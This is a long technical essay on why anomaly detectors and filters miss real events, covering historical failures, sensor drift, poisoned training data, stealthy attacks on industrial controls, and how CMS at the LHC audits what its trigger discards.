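The crew might have crashed even without this problem, since they never mentioned the stall aloud and hadn't responded correctly to the first 54 seconds of warning. The BEA still recommended reviewing how the warning works at very low measured speeds. The problem would have been smaller if the system had distinguished between "no stall" and "unknown", which sounded the same in the cockpit.

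### The ozone hole: values that were flagged but not deleted

In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that ozone over their Antarctic station was falling sharply every spring. The October average had dropped from about 300 Dobson units, the standard measure of ozone, to about 200. NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had measured ozone over the same region since late 1978, so people wondered why NASA hadn't announced the ozone hole first.

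In *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), Bhartia and McPeters, two NASA scientists who worked on the data, write that NASA's software kept ozone values below 180 units but flagged them as suspect, because nobody had measured ozone that low before. In 1984 the team noticed a large cluster of flags over Antarctica in the data from October 1983. This account contradicts a popular story that the software deleted the low values as errors.

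The team then compared the satellite's values with those from a ground station at the South Pole, which reported about 300 units. The ground station's values were wrong, but the comparison suggested that the satellite's were. The British paper came out three months before the NASA scientists were due to present their results at a conference in August 1985.

The flag therefore delayed the discovery but did not destroy the evidence. Once scientists trusted the low values, they could go back and map how the hole had grown since 1979. If the software had deleted those values, those years would have been much harder to reconstruct. A second sensor would have helped only if it was right, because a rule requiring two instruments to agree would have rejected the low readings that revealed the ozone hole.

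### Do learned filters fail in the same ways?

A learned filter can also fail by giving real events low scores. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an example. Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, made the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital.

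At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, Epic's sepsis model would have raised an alert in 18% of stays and missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. Alerts on a random 18% of stays would have caught about 18% of the cases, so the model's 33% was slightly better than chance. Only 183 of the cases it caught were patients who hadn't received antibiotics promptly. The doctors could still examine every patient, but an operator who saw only the model's alerts would have missed two thirds of the cases.

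Learned filters can also lose track of a trend. In March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 report, the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its label for her between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. After each change, it no longer used her earlier positions to predict her path, so it often treated her as stationary even though she was walking steadily into the car's path.

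A fixed rule then delayed the car's response by another second. Uber had found that its software gave false alarms about emergencies, so it programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to any emergency it detected. The software recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, and the alert to the safety driver sounded with 0.2 seconds left. The driver had been looking at a phone, an extreme case of the complacency described in the previous section.

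Most of the older failures could happen with learned filters too. A reading of 103°F gives a neural network no more information about the inside of the bearing than it gives a fixed threshold. Ranking and delivery usually happen after detection, so a better detection model wouldn't have made the Salem alert more visible to a busy analyst. A model also needs past readings to recognise a trend, so an autoencoder that scores each second of vibration separately could miss a slow rise.

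Most detectors trained on normal data would give an extreme value, such as a bearing at 253°F, a very high anomaly score. The main risk is that software around the detector discards "impossible" values before they reach the model or rejects the alert afterwards, as happened at New Castle. A model trained on operators' past decisions could also learn to dismiss the alerts they habitually dismissed. An engineer can find such a problem in a fixed rule by reading the code, but finding it in a learned model usually requires tests on the right cases.

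| Mechanism | Example | Does it carry over to learned filters? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong measurement | The Salem detector read 103°F while the bearing was on fire | Yes, because the model receives the same reading |
| Single readings judged without their trend | The crew's alarm at East Palestine ignored a rise of 65°F in 11 miles | Yes, unless the model receives past readings and keeps track of them, which Uber's software failed to do |
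| Low priority | The Salem alert went only to a desk whose analyst was busy with more urgent ones | Yes, because ranking usually happens after detection |
| Silent failure | FirstEnergy's alarms stopped for almost 90 minutes before operators realised | Yes, and a model can also keep running while it scores real faults as normal |
| Rejection of extreme values as errors | Air France 447's stall warning stopped at very low measured speeds, and NASA's software flagged record-low ozone as suspect | Partly, because detectors usually score extremes highly but the software around them may reject them |

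## What happens when conditions change or someone attacks the sensors?

Drift is a gradual change in what normal readings look like, or in the sensor itself. In the factory with 10,000 vibration sensors, grease thickens in cold weather, so healthy motors shake differently in January than in July. Motors also shake more as they age, often long before they need repair. *What changes after deployment?* (Pavan, Pezzarossa and colleagues, 2026) lists ageing, temperature and mechanical stress as causes of change in the sensors themselves.

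Other changes are sudden. A cleaner may knock a sensor off and put it back ten centimetres away, or the factory may install a press that shakes everything near it. Benmachiche and colleagues also cite software updates. They found that most detectors for small devices either use a fixed definition of normal or need a data centre to retrain them.

### Fixed detectors and learning detectors

A fixed detector keeps comparing new readings with old conditions. Suppose cold weather raises every sensor's normal score by one standard deviation. If the scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that used to flag 0.1% of normal readings now flags 1.8%, and the factory's 14,400 false alarms a day become about 264,000. Even when both sensors in a pair must agree, false alarms rise from seven a day to about 2,400, because the weather affects both.

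Downward drift in the scores is harder to notice because the drop in false alarms looks like an improvement. If the scores fall by one standard deviation, false alarms drop to about 300 a day, but the share of faults that each sensor catches also falls, from 95% to 74%.

A detector that keeps learning can update its baseline as the weather changes. But a bearing that wears out over several weeks can produce the same slow rise in readings as a change of season, and the detector will adapt to both unless it has other information to tell them apart.

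### Why a sliding window misses a slow ramp

The z-score detector with a sliding window, described earlier, shows how completely a learning detector can miss a slow fault. Suppose the readings rise by the same amount b each time, without any noise, until the ramp fills the window. The window then holds b, 2b, 3b and so on up to nb, and the node scores the next reading, (n + 1)b:

mean = (n + 1)b / 2

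standard deviation = b × √(n(n + 1) / 12)

z = ((n + 1)b − mean) / standard deviation = √(3(n + 1) / n)

The slope b cancels out of the score because a steeper ramp moves each reading further from the average and spreads out the readings in the window by the same factor. With a window of 100 readings the score is 1.74, and with longer windows it approaches √3, or 1.73. Even a window of two readings gives only 2.1, so the ramp never reaches a threshold of 3.

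A steep ramp can still trigger the detector at first, while the window mostly holds steady readings from before the ramp. Suppose a node measures a bearing's temperature once a minute, the normal noise has a standard deviation of one degree, and the window holds 100 readings. If the bearing starts to warm by one degree a minute, the score passes 3 at the fourth reading. It falls below 3 again after about half an hour, although the bearing is still heating up. If we ignore the noise in each new reading, the score never reaches 3 for any ramp slower than about a quarter of a degree a minute.

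Now suppose the bearing warms by one degree an hour. After a day it is 24 degrees hotter, but its average score is only about 0.8. Random noise pushes roughly 11 readings a day over the threshold instead of the usual 5. An operator would probably take the extra alerts for false alarms.

With a fixed baseline, the CUSUM running total would detect the same ramp in about an hour, but it would also flag every change of season.

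A detector can miss slow drift even when its baseline is fixed. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) added false drift to the sensor readings of four simulated robots. The detectors predicted each reading from the one before and compared their prediction errors with a fixed baseline. For each robot, the detection rate jumped from nearly zero to nearly 100% within a narrow range of drift speeds, and slower drift went unnoticed. Any detector that predicts one step ahead could plausibly have the same problem, because slow drift changes the reading very little in one step.

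None of Hong's detectors caught a drift that rose and fell in a regular cycle, as outdoor temperatures do every day. Hong attributes this to the ups and downs cancelling out. The drift's small size may also have mattered, since it never exceeded 0.5 units, while a steady drift of 0.003 units a step reached 2.1 by the end of a run. A moderate drift made a one-legged hopping robot fall after about 25 steps, before any detector had fired.

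### Limiting how fast the baseline may move

Engineers can let the baseline follow slow changes but limit how fast it moves. If outdoor temperatures rise by 30 degrees over six months, a baseline that can move up to two degrees a week will keep up. A bearing that warms by one degree an hour would be three degrees above that baseline in about three hours.

The cap has two drawbacks. The detector still learns to treat a fault as normal if it develops more slowly than two degrees a week. And after a sudden but harmless change, such as the new press, affected nodes keep raising false alarms until the baseline catches up or a person resets it. If each of the factory's nodes needed two resets a year, staff would have to approve about 55 a day. At five minutes each, that is more than four hours of work a day, and someone approving that many may well approve a reset for a node that has detected a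 real fault.

A second measurement can make much of this work unnecessary. Subtracting the air temperature from the bearing's temperature removes most of the seasonal change without moving the baseline. Comparing a bearing with others of the same type removes changes that affect them all, but it also hides a fault they all share, such as the bad batch of grease described earlier.

### What tests of learning systems show

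Pavan and colleagues reviewed about 70 works on small devices that learn after installation, nearly all of them on microcontrollers. They sort the works by how often conditions change. Some devices adapt once, to the place where they are installed or the person who uses them. Others have to adapt repeatedly as conditions change, and a third group has to learn new things without forgetting the old.

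All the anomaly detectors in their list of real applications adapt only once. They include monitors for a fan, industrial machinery, drivers' behaviour and heart signals. Learning on site makes sense because no two fans vibrate alike, but if a machine is already faulty when the detector is installed, the detector will learn to treat the fault as normal. These tests also provide little evidence of how well the detectors work two winters later.

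Sensor calibration was the only real application the survey found under continuing drift. One system corrects a pressure sensor using occasional reference measurements, and another corrects a motion sensor for the effects of heat. The pressure system can learn from its reference measurements, but an anomaly detector rarely has correct answers to learn from because nobody confirms that apparently uneventful hours were normal.

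The survey also found that researchers usually test learning devices offline, on recorded data. Many method papers assume a supply of correct labels that a node in the field wouldn't have. None of the works on continuing drift reported energy use, although a device that never stops learning uses energy to learn for as long as it runs.

In *YUTELA*, Yao, Ardabili and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger system on 31 existing security cameras at a college, a dining complex, a market and an arts centre. A computer at each site looks for unusual movement by people, using a separate model for each camera. The system labels its own recent data as normal or abnormal and keeps only the normal data. Once a camera has collected about a million frames with people in them, a central server retrains that camera's model and sends it back.

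In 170 hours of operation, the system retrained models 101 times. Busy cameras collected data faster, so the dining complex accounted for 59 of these updates and the college for nine. The average update took between four and eight minutes, depending on the site. Together, they used about 6.6% of one graphics processor's time, which shows that retraining a separate model for every camera is practical and takes little computing time.

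Yao and colleagues didn't measure detection accuracy before or after the updates, so their results don't show whether the new models were any better. They also warn that the system may add anomalies it fails to detect to its "normal" data. The risk looks considerable, because the behaviour detector has an AUC of only 0.649 on a public benchmark (0.5 would be guessing), so that data may well contain many anomalies.

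Yao and colleagues plan to use feedback from the people who receive alerts. That should help with false alarms, but users can't correct a missed event unless they hear about it some other way. Staging the same incidents every few updates would test for missed events more directly. The team already staged incidents to time the alerts, which took between 7 and 15 seconds on average.

### When abnormal readings enter the training data

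In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) measured how much bad training data harms detectors. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings from SWaT, a water-treatment plant built for security research, then trained them again with attack readings mixed in, equal to 1% to 10% of the normal data. In other tests, they added noise to normal readings, which had little effect.

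The table shows five of the detectors. The worst result is the lowest average F1 in any of the 12 tests.

| Detector | F1 with clean data | Worst F1 | Miss rate with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder that reads sequences | 0.88 | 0.44 | 20% |
| Autoencoder that reads single moments | 0.87 | 0.57 | 20% |
| Distance to similar past readings | 0.85 | 0.20 | 23% |
| One-class support vector machine | 0.81 | 0.75 | 29% |
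| Isolation forest | 0.73 | 0.73 | 42% |

Contamination of just 1% halved the sequence autoencoder's score. The isolation forest's score hardly changed, but the detector missed 42% of attack readings even with clean data, so robustness alone is a poor reason to choose a detector.

The test may exaggerate the damage from contamination. For most detectors, Ozbek and colleagues split the recordings at random, so an attack reading in the training data could come from just before or after one in the test data. A detector that looks for similar past readings would then find a near-copy of the attack in its training data. The test is fair for a fault that continues after the detector has learned it as normal, but it is weaker evidence of whether the detector would miss a new kind of fault.

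Engineers can guard against contamination by running every updated model on stored recordings of known faults and rejecting it if it misses any that the old model caught. A factory without such recordings would have to stage some faults. Keeping a frozen copy of the original model also helps, because a growing gap between its scores and the new model's shows how much what counts as normal has changed. The frozen copy takes up memory, though, and the gap will also grow every year for harmless reasons.

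### The same blind spot in thousands of nodes

When a manufacturer puts the same model on 10,000 nodes, they all have the same blind spots. Suppose each sensor misses 5% of faults. If the misses are independent, three sensors on one bearing all miss the same fault about once in 8,000 faults. But if 4% of faults are a type of crack that the model always scores as normal, all three sensors miss at least that 4%, and adding more sensors with the same model wouldn't catch them.

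Identical nodes can also fail together after an update. Installing a new model on 100 nodes first would quickly reveal a jump in false alarms, but hardly ever a rise in missed faults. The factory has about one fault a day, so a group of 100 nodes would have one every 100 days on average. Engineers would therefore also need to test the model on recorded or staged faults before a wider rollout.

Using several kinds of model can reduce shared failures. Ozbek and colleagues found that bad data that severely impaired some detectors barely affected others. But the models also need different inputs. Hong tried three types of detector that all relied on the same prediction errors, and all three missed the cyclical drift.

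Using a variety of models takes more memory, and it costs more because engineers have to test and update each one. Combining the models' outputs involves the same trade-off between false alarms and missed anomalies as combining sensors.

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

Benmachiche and colleagues found that researchers have hardly ever tested small anomaly detectors against deliberate attacks. Unlike a worn bearing, an attacker can adapt to the detector. Someone who knows the threshold can falsify readings enough to cause damage without setting off an alert. According to *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017), past attacks on industrial systems seem to have favoured hidden methods like this, and the Stuxnet worm is the famous example.

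In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) assumed that the attacker knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and carries out only attacks that the detector misses. The usual measure of a detector, the share of attacks it catches, is useless against such an attacker. They instead measured how much damage a hidden attack can do in a given time and compared this with how often the detector raises false alarms.

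How much error an attacker can add without triggering an alert depends heavily on the test. With a threshold of 3 standard deviations on single readings, an attacker can add a constant error of almost 3 standard deviations to every reading. With the CUSUM settings used earlier, any error above 0.5 keeps adding to the running total, which triggers an alert at 5, so the attacker can add only about 0.5 per reading in the long run. In practice, both limits are lower because noise can trigger an alert when the added error is close to the limit.

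Urbina and colleagues tested this on a water tank in a SWaT-type plant. The attacker reported a lower water level than the real one to keep the tank filling. When the detector tested each reading separately, hidden attacks could make the tank overflow unless the threshold was so low that false alarms became very frequent. A cumulative test prevented a spill at a setting that gave about one false alarm every 170 minutes.

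That rate is about eight false alarms a day for one tank, so a hundred similar tanks would produce more than 800 a day. The figure is rough because the researchers measured false alarms for only eight hours, and at that rate they would expect about three in that time.

Even a good detector may only slow an attacker down. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage filters and pipes. This took more than five minutes with the best of three models and less than three with the others, but no model could prevent it indefinitely. The extra minutes help only if something else, such as a separate acidity sensor or a mechanical limit on the pump, stops the attack.

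Physical cross-checks make hidden attacks harder because the attacker has to falsify several measurements consistently. For example, the water level in a tank should rise by the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the tank's area. If the flow meters show water coming in and the reported level barely moves, something is wrong. Using data from a large American water utility, Urbina and colleagues found that a model of two related signals limited hidden attacks better than a model of one, provided the attacker controlled only one of the two signals.

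But someone has to find these relationships and keep them up to date. A leak or a new pipe can break them and cause false alarms. If an attacker controls all the sensors, pumps and valves, every measurement can agree while the plant is in danger. A cross-check should therefore include at least one instrument that the attacker can't reach through the same network.

Another check uses the direction of the errors. Normal readings fall above and below the prediction about equally often, but an attacker who wants to push a tank's level up usually has to keep the error on one side. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) describes a monitor that detects this. A simple version could flag 20 readings in a row on the same side. Chance alone would produce about 14 such runs in the factory's 14.4 million daily readings, and seasonal drift would add many more.

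An attacker can also shift a learning detector's baseline first and do the damage later. The cap on how fast the baseline can move limits this attack as well as the slow fault. At two degrees a week, moving the baseline by 20 degrees would take ten weeks. A second limit, on the total distance from the original baseline, would require a person to review the change sooner, but it would also mean more resets.

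### Impersonating a sensor

If messages carry no proof of origin, an attacker with a radio can send false readings under a real sensor's name. In *SIDE*, Birhan (2026) tried to detect this from the readings alone. The experiment dates from 2022 but was published in 2026. Birhan assumed that the attacker can join the unprotected link between a sensor and its gateway and replace the sensor's readings, but excluded attackers who study the real sensor and imitate it.

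Birhan trained a neural network on 20,000 readings taken once a second from one indoor temperature sensor. The network predicts the next reading, and the detector flags a stretch of data if the average prediction error is more than six standard deviations above normal. In the test, a second sensor of the same type, in a hotter place outdoors, acted as the impostor. The test used 3,600 readings from each sensor.

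The full-size model was right 99.98% of the time, a version with 16-bit weights 99.97%, and one with 8-bit weights 98.2%. All three detected when a recording switched from the real sensor to the impostor. The models ran on an ordinary computer because the software for the intended microcontroller didn't yet support this kind of network.

These figures are very weak evidence about detecting impersonation. The impostor's readings were about 11 degrees higher on average, so a single rule flagging anything above 42 degrees would have separated nearly all of them. Birhan also chose the threshold after looking at the test data, and says the study shows detection of a large temperature shift rather than a false identity.

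The study doesn't report detection and false alarm rates separately, and the surviving records don't show whether the accuracy figure covers both the genuine sensor and the impostor or only the impostor. This matters because if the 8-bit model's 1.8% error rate applied to genuine readings, a node that checked every second would raise about 1,550 false alarms a day.

A sensor's noise may identify it better than its average reading. A study listed on CPS-VO, an online research archive, used noise to identify many sensors in two water testbeds with an accuracy above 90%. The method also caught hidden attacks designed to get past ordinary statistical tests. But at 90% accuracy, checking each of the factory's 10,000 sensors once would misidentify about 1,000.

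Signed messages address the problem more directly. The node uses a secret key to compute a short code from each message and a counter, and the gateway checks the code. An outsider without the key can't produce a valid code, and the counter lets the gateway detect old messages that someone has recorded and resent.

The main drawback of signing messages on a slow radio is the added size. A common type of digital signature takes 64 bytes, which would bring the 20-byte summary to 84 bytes, more than the 51 that LoRaWAN allows at its slowest setting. A 16-byte authentication code, computed with a key shared with the gateway, would fit. Every node should have its own key so that someone who steals one node can impersonate only that one, although staff then have to store and replace 10,000 keys.

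A valid authentication code proves which node sent a reading, but the reading can still be false. Someone can warm a temperature sensor with a hairdryer, and the node will sign the result, so the network still needs to check readings against other instruments.

### Flooding the operator

An attacker who can't hide an event may try to bury it under false alarms. If the control module shows the 20 highest-scoring reports a day, one hijacked node can fill the list by sending 20 extreme readings. Even if the operator sees every alarm, dozens of false ones take time to check and make the next real one easier to dismiss. An attacker may not need to break into anything, since a mass notification was enough to set off Google's earthquake warnings.

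The module can limit how many places on the list each node may take. With a limit of two, an attacker would need ten nodes to fill the list. The module can also reserve some places for other parts of the site and show the flood as one alarm, with a count of its reports.

These limits can hide a real emergency, because a fire also sets off many sensors in the same area. The module should therefore never treat a sudden burst of reports as proof that they are false. Signed messages keep outsiders from adding reports, but they don't stop someone from triggering false ones by shaking the sensors.

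False alerts can do more harm when machines respond automatically. If a node can stop a cooling pump, an attacker can stop production by triggering the node. Urbina and colleagues suggest judging automatic responses by the damage a false one could cause. They cite an earlier system that replaced suspicious sensor readings with predictions and was designed so that a false alarm could never make the plant unsafe. Requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm the anomaly before an irreversible action gives similar protection but delays the response to real faults.

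### Taking over the control module

A compromised control module is worse than any single compromised sensor because it can suppress every alarm while the nodes keep working normally. Heartbeats from the nodes won't reveal the problem. The operator sees no alarms, as happened to FirstEnergy's operators before the 2003 blackout.

The most important defence is a second path that bypasses the filter for the most dangerous events. A gas detector can sound a siren through its own cable, and a mechanical valve can release pressure without any software. These devices need separate wiring and maintenance, and their false alarms reach people unfiltered. Test alarms sent from a sensor to the operator's screen can reveal a module that suppresses everything, but they may miss one that lets the tests through and suppresses only selected alarms.

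Gateways can also keep a record of every report in storage that the control module can't change. At 20 bytes a minute from each node, a year of summaries from the whole factory takes about 105 gigabytes, which fits on an inexpensive drive. The record is useful only if someone regularly compares it with what the module showed, for example through random audits.

The control module shouldn't be able to replace the models on the nodes by itself, because an attacker who took it over could give all 10,000 nodes the same blind spot in one update. Engineers can have each node reject any update that isn't signed with a key they keep offline. This slows down urgent repairs, because a person has to fetch the key and approve every new model.

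## How can people check what was discarded?

Once a filter has deleted a reading, nobody can check whether it showed a real event. This problem is extreme at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a machine near Geneva where physicists collide protons. CMS, one of the LHC's large experiments, deletes nearly all its data within microseconds of measuring it. Its physicists have to judge the filter without seeing most of what it rejected, and several of their methods would also work in a factory.

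### The first filter at CMS

Bunches of protons cross inside CMS 40 million times a second. Each crossing can involve tens of proton collisions, but the detector records them together, so the filter treats a crossing as one collision. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) puts the raw data at about 40 terabytes a second. At that rate, CMS produces more data in a twentieth of a second than the factory with 10,000 vibration sensors produces in a day (1.7 terabytes). Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics*, write that recording everything, as many experiments used to do, is no longer technically or economically feasible.

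*Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) describes the first filter, the Level-1 trigger. It cuts the 40 million collisions a second to about 100,000, or one in 400, and has 3.8 microseconds for each decision. It runs on FPGAs, chips whose circuits engineers can rewire for a particular task. A second filter, which is ordinary software, examines the full detector data and keeps a few thousand collisions a second.

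The first filter keeps a collision if any one of 141 hand-designed rules accepts it. Some rules detect a specific known process well but are little use for anything else. Others accept any collision above an energy threshold. Physicists have to set these thresholds high to limit how much data gets through, so new kinds of low-energy particles could go unrecorded.

A rule designed to find an expected signal can be worse than no rule at finding a different one. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (Vami, 2026) describes searches through recorded data for unusual jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. Selecting jets with two cores helped physicists find a simulated two-core signal, but it worked markedly worse than no selection for a signal with three cores.

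### Two detectors for unexpected collisions

CMS has added two learned anomaly detectors, AXOL1TL and CICADA, to the first filter. AXOL1TL scores a list of the particles, jets and energy totals that other parts of the filter have already identified. CICADA works earlier in the chain and scores a coarse 18-by-14-pixel image of where particles deposited energy. A decision takes 50 to 80 nanoseconds.

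Both are autoencoders made small enough to fit on the chips. For CICADA, the team distilled a network of about 300,000 parameters (the teacher) into one of about 10,000 (the student). Ordinary collisions rarely produce high anomaly scores, so the team also trains the student on some unusual collisions. This helps the student match the teacher on unfamiliar collisions, but only on those similar to the added examples.

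The ordinary collisions used for training come from "Zero Bias" data, a sample that CMS records at random. The anomaly detectors therefore learn what collisions usually look like, rather than what the other rules usually accept. The sample may contain a few collisions with unknown physics, but too few to affect the training.

*Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) reports that the two detectors selected more than four billion collisions for permanent storage in 2024. The other rules in the first filter would have rejected almost 740 million of these. They would have kept the rest, about four fifths, partly because the detectors favour collisions with many particles and high energies, which the older rules already accept. Vami puts the extra load at less than 1% of the first filter's output, counting only collisions that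 no other rule would have kept.

That is a small sacrifice for some protection against blind spots. A factory could do something similar by reserving one or two of its operator's daily alarms for reports that only a second kind of detector has flagged.

Some evidence suggests that the scores are meaningful. Two known particles, the J/psi and the Z boson, stand out clearly in AXOL1TL's selection, although it was given no information about either. The rarer Z boson stands out more. This is a good check on AXOL1TL, but it can't show how well AXOL1TL would find a particle nobody has thought of.

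The unusual collisions aren't discoveries yet. Quantum processes are random, so physicists draw conclusions from the statistics of many collisions. The CMS Collaboration writes that the new data need further analysis before they support meaningful physics conclusions. The separate search for unusual jets used five methods, and the largest excess any of them found was 2.9 standard deviations, below the 5 that physicists normally require for a discovery.

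The detectors' scores also drift with the number of collisions per crossing and the condition of the equipment, so CMS has to monitor the detectors constantly and retrain them occasionally.

*Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) describes a 2025 update to AXOL1TL. This fifth version added a new way of extracting features and went back to the usual autoencoder score. It passed the same amount of data as the fourth version but kept more of most simulated test signals. A sixth version is in development. ATLAS, another LHC experiment, has also installed its first anomaly detector but is starting cautiously. The detector passes one collision a second at the first filter, and the target is 500.

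### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Most of the first filter's thresholds stay fixed for long periods, but conditions change within hours. As a run uses up protons, fewer of them collide in each crossing and the energy totals fall. Fewer collisions then pass a fixed threshold, so the experiment throws away collisions it had the capacity to keep.

Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, tested a controller that adjusts the threshold after every batch of 20,000 collisions:

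change in threshold = a × (pass rate − target) + b × (change in that gap since the last batch)

The constants a and b set how strongly the controller reacts. The controller raises the threshold if too many collisions pass and lowers it if too few do. With a target of one in 400, only about 50 collisions in each batch pass, so chance alone moves the measured rate by about 14%. A controller connected to the live detector would receive far more data and could measure the rate much more precisely.

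The controller kept up to 70% more of the wanted signals than fixed thresholds did in simulation, and up to 25% more with real CMS data from 2016. The wanted signals were simulated in both cases. The team set the fixed thresholds at the start of the run, when collisions were busiest, which makes them an easy baseline to beat. CMS hasn't used the controller to decide what to keep.

In *Learning to Trigger*, Ding, Emami and colleagues replaced the formula with a model trained by trial and error. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* reports that, on the same 2016 run, the best version kept the pass rate of an energy-based rule within tolerance 99% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventional controller. For an anomaly detector, the share rose from 41% to 69%. The abstract on the conference's website gives smaller improvements, of 40% and 25%. With the steadier rate, however,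 the energy-based rule kept about two percentage points less of one of the two test signals.

Copying this controller in a factory would be risky because it could hide a sudden rise in faults, just as a fixed alert budget would. At CMS, interesting collisions are so rare that they hardly affect the total pass rate. In a factory, the rise in faults would still show up in a record of the threshold. If the threshold climbs while the number of alarms stays level, the readings have changed.

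People also need a record of the threshold at each moment, because without it they cannot later work out why a reading failed. Emami and colleagues leave open how best to record the changing settings and how people should be able to intervene.

### What to keep

A random sample of discarded readings is the most useful thing to store. Records of accepted readings can't show what a lower threshold would have caught, because the readings between that threshold and the current one were discarded. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* warns of the same problem when new filters are trained on old filter logs.

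The node has to choose the sample at random, before it computes the score. A sample of 30,000 from the factory's 14.4 million daily decisions (one a minute from each sensor) would require each node to send three one-second recordings a day. At 2,000 bytes each, the three recordings together would need about 30 LoRaWAN messages at the fastest setting, which is manageable.

Nodes can also store all their raw data for a while and overwrite the oldest. One vibration sensor produces 173 megabytes a day, so a 32-gigabyte memory card would hold about six months of data. Writing to the card uses energy, so a battery-powered node might be able to keep only the last few hours.

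The operator then needs a way to recall the stored data. An hour of raw vibration data takes up 7.2 megabytes. Sending it over LTE-M would use less than 1% of the energy in two AA batteries. Sending it over LoRaWAN would take about 12 days because of the limit on transmission time, so a technician would have to fetch the memory card. It also helps to recall the same hour from neighbouring nodes for comparison.

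The node should stop overwriting its stored data as soon as an alarm sounds or a machine breaks down. After the East Palestine derailment, new recordings had replaced the locomotives' video before investigators could collect it.

The control module should log every alert it suppresses, with the score, the threshold, the model version and the rule responsible. At 32 bytes per entry, the factory's 14,400 daily false alarms would take less than half a megabyte. Each node could also log all its decisions in the same format, using 46 kilobytes a day.

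Recording why something was discarded lets people count how often each rule suppresses something. Before the New Castle derailment, a daily count of direction mismatches might have revealed that the detector's wheel sensors were swapped, because they had probably been giving the wrong direction for other trains too.

Before a new filter takes over, engineers can also run it alongside the old one without letting it discard anything. *Real-time Anomaly Detection at the L1 Trigger of CMS Experiment* describes a test copy of the equipment that makes the first filter's final decision. The copy receives the same data, but its output doesn't affect what CMS records. In the factory, people could review only the cases where the two filters disagree, which would take much less time than reviewing everything.

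### The limits of random audits

If reviewers check 30,000 randomly chosen discarded readings and find no real event, the 95% upper bound on the share of all discarded readings that showed real events is about 1 in 10,000. This bound is the share p at which the chance of finding no real events in n readings, (1 − p)^n, falls to 5%. For large samples, it is about 3/n.

At 14.4 million decisions a day, a miss rate of one in 10,000 still allows about 1,440 missed events a day. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that reviewers spend one second on each reading and find no missed events.

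| Readings reviewed | Upper bound | Missed events a day it still allows | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14,400 | 50 minutes |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1,440 | 8.3 hours |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 144 | 83 hours |
| 43.2 million | 1 in 14.4 million | 1 | 12,000 hours |

The work in the last row would take one person about six years full-time. Even that wouldn't give a precise enough result, because the factory has only about one fault a day and the sensors miss about one in 20 of them.

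CMS would face the same problem with its random sample. In the 2016 run that Emami and colleagues used, the sample contained 1.99 million collisions from more than 16 hours. If physicists searched it for a new kind of collision and found none, such collisions could still be happening about 60 times a second.

These bounds also assume that reviewers recognise every event they see. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers when cancers were rare, as described earlier. If reviewers of vibration readings missed 30% of events, the upper bound for 30,000 readings would rise from 1,440 to about 2,060 a day. Mixing known faults into the audit would show how many the reviewers miss.

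A random audit is still worth doing because it can reveal a large failure, such as an update that makes the model score a common fault as normal. It is also the only one of these checks that covers every kind of reading. But a clean result is very weak evidence that no rare events were discarded.

### Where to look instead

Checking one reading from each node is a much better way to find lasting faults than auditing readings at random. Suppose a bearing is failing and its node scores it as normal all day. That produces 1,440 missed readings, and a random audit of 30,000 readings would include none of them about one time in 20. Checking one reading from each of the 10,000 nodes would always include that bearing, and reviewers would have a third as many readings to check. They would still have to recognise the fault from a second of vibration, and they would almost always miss an event that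 lasts only a minute.

Another option is to sample readings just below the threshold, where the filter came closest to raising an alert. If scores follow a bell curve and the sensors flag 0.1% of normal readings and 95% of faulty ones, 84% of the missed faulty readings fall in a narrow band below the threshold. Only 0.9% of normal readings, or about 130,000 a day, fall in that band. If reviewers check a sample of 30,000 readings from the band and find no faults, the upper bound for the band is about 13 missed faulty readings a day.

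This sample leaves out faults that the model rates as completely normal, which may be the most worrying ones. Engineers should therefore split reviewers' time between the band and a random sample of everything else. When they estimate how many events were missed in total, they have to give each event from the random sample more weight, because it represents many more unchecked readings.

Test events measure the miss rate directly, so they need far fewer checks. If a filter catches all 59 of 59 staged faults, its miss rate for that kind of fault is below 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes 299 faults without a miss. Shaking a motor's casing tests everything from the sensor's mounting to the control module, while feeding a recording into the model tests only the software. The system has to label test events so that nobody dismantles a healthy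 motor and models that keep learning don't train on them.

CMS physicists test their searches of recorded data in two ways. They add simulated signals of different strengths to simulated data and repeat the whole analysis, including the training. They also treat a known particle as if it were unknown. Vami describes a method that had no labelled examples of the top quark but picked it out of real data with a naive significance above ten standard deviations. The physicists then looked at what the most unusual jets had in common and found the top quark's mass and other properties.

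Engineers could choose a known type of fault, leave it out of all training and tuning, and then check whether the detector finds it. This is a better guide to unknown faults than testing on the faults they used to set the threshold. It still can't show whether the detector would find a fault unlike any on record.

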